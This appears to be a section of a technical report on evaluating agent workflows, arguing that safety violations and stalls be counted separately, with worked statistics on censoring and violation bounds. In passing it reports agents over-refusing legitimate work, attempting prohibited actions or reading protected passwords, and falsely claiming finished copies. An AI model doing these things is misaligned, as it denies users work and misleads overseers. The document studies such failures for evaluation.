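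The researchers set the mix of harmless and dangerous changes and mostly used small open models, so these rates don't predict the rates in a deployed workflow. The method should still carry over to LoopSkill. A tester could submit pairs of reports, one referring to the right patch and one to an older version, then count the matching reports that the gateway rejects and the mismatched ones it accepts. Zhao and colleagues call for a future study that measures both errors.

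## Reporting safety and liveness as separate outcomes

A plain success rate counts both stalls and safety violations as failures, so it doesn't distinguish a good patch that the gate wrongly blocked from an untested patch that reached the main branch. Every run therefore needs two labels, one for whether any event broke a stated safety property and one for how the run ended.

### The outcome table

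Here is how runs of the bug-repair workflow could fill the table:

| | Completed | Correctly refused | Stalled | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | The gate merges a tested patch | The planner declines a request to delete the tests | The gate waits for a report that never comes | The merge request times out and nobody can tell whether it worked |
| Violation | The gate merges an untested patch | An agent reads protected passwords, then declines the job | An agent guesses a password, then runs out of steps | The log shows two workers in the database at once, then breaks off |

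A run with a violation stays in the bottom row whatever happens next. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels a run "late refusal" if the model raises a safety concern only after a violation. If the log is too incomplete to rule out a violation, the run should be counted separately from both rows.

Telling a correct refusal from a stall requires knowing whether the task was permitted. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, has a separate category, over-refusal, for agents that refuse legitimate work. In the table above, an over-refusal counts as a stall because the workflow could have reached its goal but didn't.

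Published results show how much one rate can hide. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on workspace tasks that expose agents to risks. Its percentages imply these counts:

| | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Not judged unsafe | 1,805 | 294 |
| Judged unsafe | 4,344 | 117 |

The completion rate was 93.7%, but only 27.5% of all runs were completed without an unsafe verdict. Because the benchmark is designed to expose agents to risks, these rates aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

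### A record for each stall

A count of stalls doesn't help anyone fix them. Each stalled run needs a short record, which for the bug-repair run with the tidied comment might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last step that advanced | Tests passed, minute 16 |
| What the workflow awaited | A review report that matches the current patch |
| Budget that ran out | Total time, 30 minutes |
| Time until detection | 14 minutes after the last advance, when the limit expired |

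If the team recorded only the exhausted budget, it might extend the deadline. Also recording the awaited item would suggest a better remedy, stopping edits during review. Detection time matters because undetected stalls use up resources. Catching forty stalls at minute ten, instead of letting each run to a thirty-minute limit, cuts the total time from 20 hours to less than seven.

Fixed reason codes let a team count stalls by cause without rereading logs. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for sharing a budget among agents, in which every refusal or uncertain outcome has a reason code. One code means an agent lacks budget of its own, so it must request a transfer or refuse. Another means a payment may already have happened, so the system must keep the money on hold and check with the payment service.

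### LoopSkill's four axes

Zhao and colleagues evaluate LoopSkill on four axes:

- Safety: whether the gateway prevents the official record from advancing on missing or mismatched evidence.
- Liveness: whether a legitimate run gets through every stage within its budget.
- Efficacy: whether the patch passes hidden tests that a separate process runs.
- Cost: the time the protocol uses, and the completed work lost because of it.

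The first three can come apart in any direction:

| Run | Safety | Liveness | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch, report blocked | Holds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Wrong patch, all paperwork in order | Holds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Correct patch, accepted with a report on an older version | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When a run produces a correct patch but its report is blocked, it is an efficacy success, because the hidden tests check only the patch, and a liveness failure, because the official record never reaches its final state. LoopSkill had seven such runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that counting them as finished would weaken the definition of finishing after the results were known, while counting them as wrong would hide real repairs. The distinction also matters in practice because a person can still recover a correct patch from a stalled run.

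The outcome table should also show whether the result was correct. If the workflow has a rule against ending with a wrong result, a wrong patch is a violation even when all its records are in order. Without such a rule, the report should still list wrong results separately from clean completions.

Two of the study's 60 runs had no efficacy score, so Zhao and colleagues left them out of the success rates. They then calculated that LoopSkill's share of correct patches over all 20 tasks was between 15 and 25 percentage points below that of the coding agent with a reviewer, depending on how the two runs would have scored. The same method works for runs in the "unknown" column of an outcome table.

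### Two workflows with 100 runs each

Suppose a team can choose between two workflows and has run each of them 100 times:

| | Clean completions | Completions with a violation | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Workflow B | 86 | 4 | 10 |

B looks better by completion rate (90% against 60%), and A looks better by violation rate (0% against 4%). The choice depends on the harm a violation does. As in the comparison of Autopilot with StateFlow, let a clean completion be worth 1, a completion with a violation cost $c$ and a stall count as 0. A is then preferable when

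$$60 > 86 - 4c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > \frac{26}{4} = 6.5$$

So the team should choose A only if one violation does more harm than 6.5 clean completions do good, which is true of a leaked customer database but probably not of a badly formatted commit message.

### Runs that never reached the dangerous step

A's record of no violations is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the only rule is that the workflow must never merge untested code. A run can break this rule only if it reaches the merge step, and only 62 of A's runs did (the 60 that finished and two that stalled there). The other 38 stalled too early to show whether they would have followed the rule.

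With no violations in $n$ independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 3.0% for $n = 100$ and 4.7% for $n = 62$. The 3.0% is a valid bound on violations per run started, as long as A keeps stalling as often as it does now. If the team fixes the stalls, more runs will reach the merge step, and 4.7% becomes the relevant figure.

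At least 90 of B's runs reached the merge step, so B's violation rate there was between 4.0% and 4.4%. This is below A's larger upper bound, which means these runs don't rule out that A breaks the rule as often as B when it reaches the merge step. To show that A's rate there is below 1%, the team would need 299 runs that reach the merge step, all without a violation, or about 480 runs in total if A keeps stalling at the same rate.

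*SABER* takes a similar approach, dividing violations by the runs it classes as "effective" rather than by all runs. A report should also name the method used to calculate a bound, because different methods give different results. For the same 62 runs, the commonly used two-sided Wilson interval has an upper end of 5.8%.

A zero can also mean that agents tried to break the rule and something stopped them. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each attempt into two factors:

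$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{agent tries}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{agent tries})$$

In one evaluation Bouke cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A report that gave only the three successes would make the agents look far more cautious than they were, and anyone relying on it would underestimate the risk of removing the barrier. Of the 102 agent evaluations Bouke audited, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones even in part.

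### Timed-out runs as censored observations

When a run hits its time limit, the observer can't tell whether it would have finished with more time. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Counting the run as one that would never finish is too pessimistic, but dropping it is too optimistic because that removes mostly slow runs. A confirmed deadlock that nothing can break should count as a stall from the moment of detection, because its outcome is already known.

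*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with censoring when only one event is of interest. A run ends when an agent makes a "claim", and a run without a claim by step 20 is censored at that step. The paper uses Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate the share of runs still without a claim after each step.

A workflow has at least two events that matter, completion and violation, and they compete, because a run that has completed cleanly can no longer break a rule. A cumulative-incidence curve handles this by showing, for each event, the share of runs in which it has come first by a given time. Let $v_t$ be the chance that a run still going at step $t$ has its first violation there, and $h_t$ the chance that it leaves the pool at step $t$ for any reason other than censoring. The share with a violation by step $K$ is

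$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} v_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1-h_j)$$

The product is the chance of reaching step $t$. Suppose a team randomly assigns different time limits to 100 runs of a workflow in advance. Half of the runs still going at minute 30 must stop then, and the others may continue to minute 60.

| Period | Runs observed | Completed cleanly | First violation | Still going at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
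| First 30 minutes | 100 | 40 | 4 | 56 |
| Next 30 minutes | 28 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The 28 runs that continued represent all 56 that were still going, so the estimated shares after an hour are

$$\text{completion: } 0.40 + 0.56 \times \frac{14}{28} = 0.68, \qquad \text{violation: } 0.04 + 0.56 \times \frac{2}{28} = 0.08$$

Counting the events gives 54% and 6%, which are too low because 28 runs never got their second half hour. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is too high if clean completions are treated as censored, because that implies finished runs could still break the rule later. It gives a violation share of $1 - 0.96 \times \frac{26}{28}$, or 10.9%.

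These estimates are sound only if the limit doesn't depend on how a run is going. If an operator stops the runs that look hopeless, the remaining runs are more likely than average to finish, and the curve will overstate completions. A similar bias can arise if a spending cap ends runs but the curve is plotted against minutes, since expensive runs may also be the ones in trouble. When every run has the same fixed limit, the curve at that limit equals the plain shares, and its earlier points show what a shorter limit would have produced.

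The report must include the attempt limit because a violation becomes more likely as more attempts are allowed. In Bouke's example, completion and an out-of-scope effect each have a 1% chance at every attempt. The effect occurs in 9.2% of runs with a limit of ten attempts and, by the same formula, in 31.8% with a limit of fifty. If both chances are 10% per attempt, the effect occurs in 44.6% of runs within ten attempts, even though the two events are still equally likely.

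In Bouke's audit, 79 of the 102 evaluations did not separate running out of budget from failing, although this count includes papers that didn't mention the distinction. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench* similarly counts some time-outs as deadlocks. Ninety of the audited evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently as it nears the limit, so its results may not apply to another limit.

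### Deadlines that stay missed

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, provide real data on how much a deadline matters. They asked agents to copy files to a particular site in a live storage service, where a copy may appear some time after the service accepts the request. A separate program checked the storage every three seconds until a deadline of 30 seconds. The researchers then scored the same 56 runs against other deadlines. The on-time counts below follow from their figures:

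| Deadline | On time | Late | Never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 37 | 19 |
| 20 seconds | 15 | 22 | 19 |
| 30 seconds | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| 40 seconds | 36 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate rises from 0% to 64% without any change in what the agents did. The 19 missing copies never arrived because agents didn't order them or gave the wrong target, so waiting longer would not have helped.

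Orzechowski and colleagues use three verdicts: "Fulfilled", "Violated" and "NotDetermined". "Violated" means that the copy missed its deadline, so in the outcome table it would be a stall or a late completion, not a violation. "NotDetermined" means that the checking program could not read enough of the storage to decide, and a failed reading never counts as success. The program's independence from the agents matters because agents claimed to have finished in 21 of the 23 runs that missed the 30-second deadline and made no such claim in nine of the 33 that met it.

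In another set of runs, a gate accepted an agent's report only after the program had confirmed the copy. If the copy missed its deadline, the system waited or called the agent again, but it kept the missed deadline on record. When the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, all 56 first attempts were late. Later attempts succeeded in 53 runs, and the other three ended as "unverified". The completion rate was therefore 95%, but the on-time rate was zero. Even without the delay, 29 of the 56 completed runs had missed their first deadline.

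In the copying task, the gate accepted 109 completions, and none turned out to be false. The reported upper bound on the rate of false completions among those accepted is 3.4%. But the program checked only the size of each copy, so the result doesn't cover corrupted files of the right length.

### Counting violations without measuring liveness

Zhu and Wang focus on violations, which in their setting can occur when agents crash or lose contact. They count six kinds separately, including two agents owning the same money and one payment being settled twice, and every count must be zero.

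Their software passed ten crash and recovery scenarios without a violation. They also tested a deliberately weakened version that refunds money after a timeout, and their checking program caught the resulting overspend. Any report of zero violations should include a test like this, because a checker that can't detect violations will also report zero.

Zhu and Wang state that these results do not establish liveness, because an agent that has lost contact and spent its share can "safely refuse forever". They report safety and timing separately, with no combined score. Orzechowski and colleagues report more about how runs end, including which late runs recovered, but their contracts cover only the conditions someone wrote into them.

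Zhu and Wang propose reporting the share of the budget that is in transit, on hold or written off as a sign of lost usefulness. One $80 payment with an unknown outcome puts 16% of a $500 budget on hold. However, their formula adds all types of resource together, which can hide a stall. One of their test budgets has 100 units of money and two calls. If both calls were on hold, the formula would give $2/102$, or about 2%, although no agent could make another call. Reporting a separate share for each resource would show that 100% of the calls were on hold.

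### When a decision needs one number

Some decisions do need a single score. A team can deploy only one of two workflows, and a training process needs one reward for each run. Anyone who chooses between A and B also puts a price on violations, whether or not they write it down, and a formula at least makes that price visible. If each stall costs $s$, a simple score is

$$\text{score} = \text{clean completions} - s \times \text{stalls} - c \times \text{violations}$$

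and A beats B when

$$c > 6.5 + 7.5s$$

If clearing up after a stall cancels out a fifth of the value of a clean completion, A is the better choice only if a violation cancels out the value of more than 8 clean completions.

The main objection to a combined score is that the right weights vary from user to user, and readers who see only the score can't substitute their own. Such a score can also hide a complete failure. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's formula gave a high score to dining philosophers who never ate. Even a pass rate can act as a combined score. In Marla and Bhatnagar's refund study, one policy passed more histories than another but completed no more refunds. *BLINDSPOT* reports, from tests of thirteen models, that a single ranking describes their safety poorly.

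Small samples add uncertainty. Four violations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 9.8%. If stalls carry no penalty and the other figures stay the same, the break-even penalty for a violation could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 clean completions, so a precise score would give a false impression of certainty.

In other cases the choice hardly depends on the price. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) gives separate counts for correct actions, unsafe actions and abstentions when agents hand work to each other. In one set of 48 cases, one arrangement took 21 correct actions and 27 unsafe ones. Another took 17 correct and 9 unsafe actions, and abstained 22 times. If abstaining costs nothing, the more cautious arrangement is better when

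$$17 - 9c > 21 - 27c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > \frac{4}{18} \approx 0.22$$

Almost anyone would put the cost of an unsafe action higher than that.

If a team can't agree on how heavily to weigh a violation, it can set a maximum violation rate and choose the workflow with the most clean completions among those that meet it. The team still has to judge what the maximum should be, and a workflow should pass only if the upper bound on its violation rate is no higher than that maximum. With a maximum of 3% at the merge step, neither A nor B would pass yet.

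A combined score should therefore come with its formula, its weights and the counts behind it. The break-even weight is often more useful than the score, because readers only have to decide whether they would set the weight above or below it.

### A reporting template

The entries below describe workflow A, with some details added for illustration.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 100 started, none excluded |
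| Limits | 30 minutes per run, fixed in advance and known to the agents |
| Definitions | Violation: merging untested code. Completion: a merged patch that passes hidden tests |
| Outcomes | 60 clean completions, 40 stalls, no violations, refusals or unknown endings |
| Exposure | 62 runs reached the merge step, with no violations (one-sided 95% upper bound 4.7%) |
| Blocked attempts | The gate stopped 3 attempts to merge untested code |
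| Stalls by awaited item | 25 a matching report, 13 the test database, 2 a lock on the main branch |
| Stall detection | Median 14 minutes after the last advance |
| Correct work in stalled runs | 11 patches passed the hidden tests |
| Cost | Model charges, running time and human interventions, with stalled runs included |
| Combined score, if needed | Formula and prices, with the break-even against B: $c = 6.5 + 7.5s$ |
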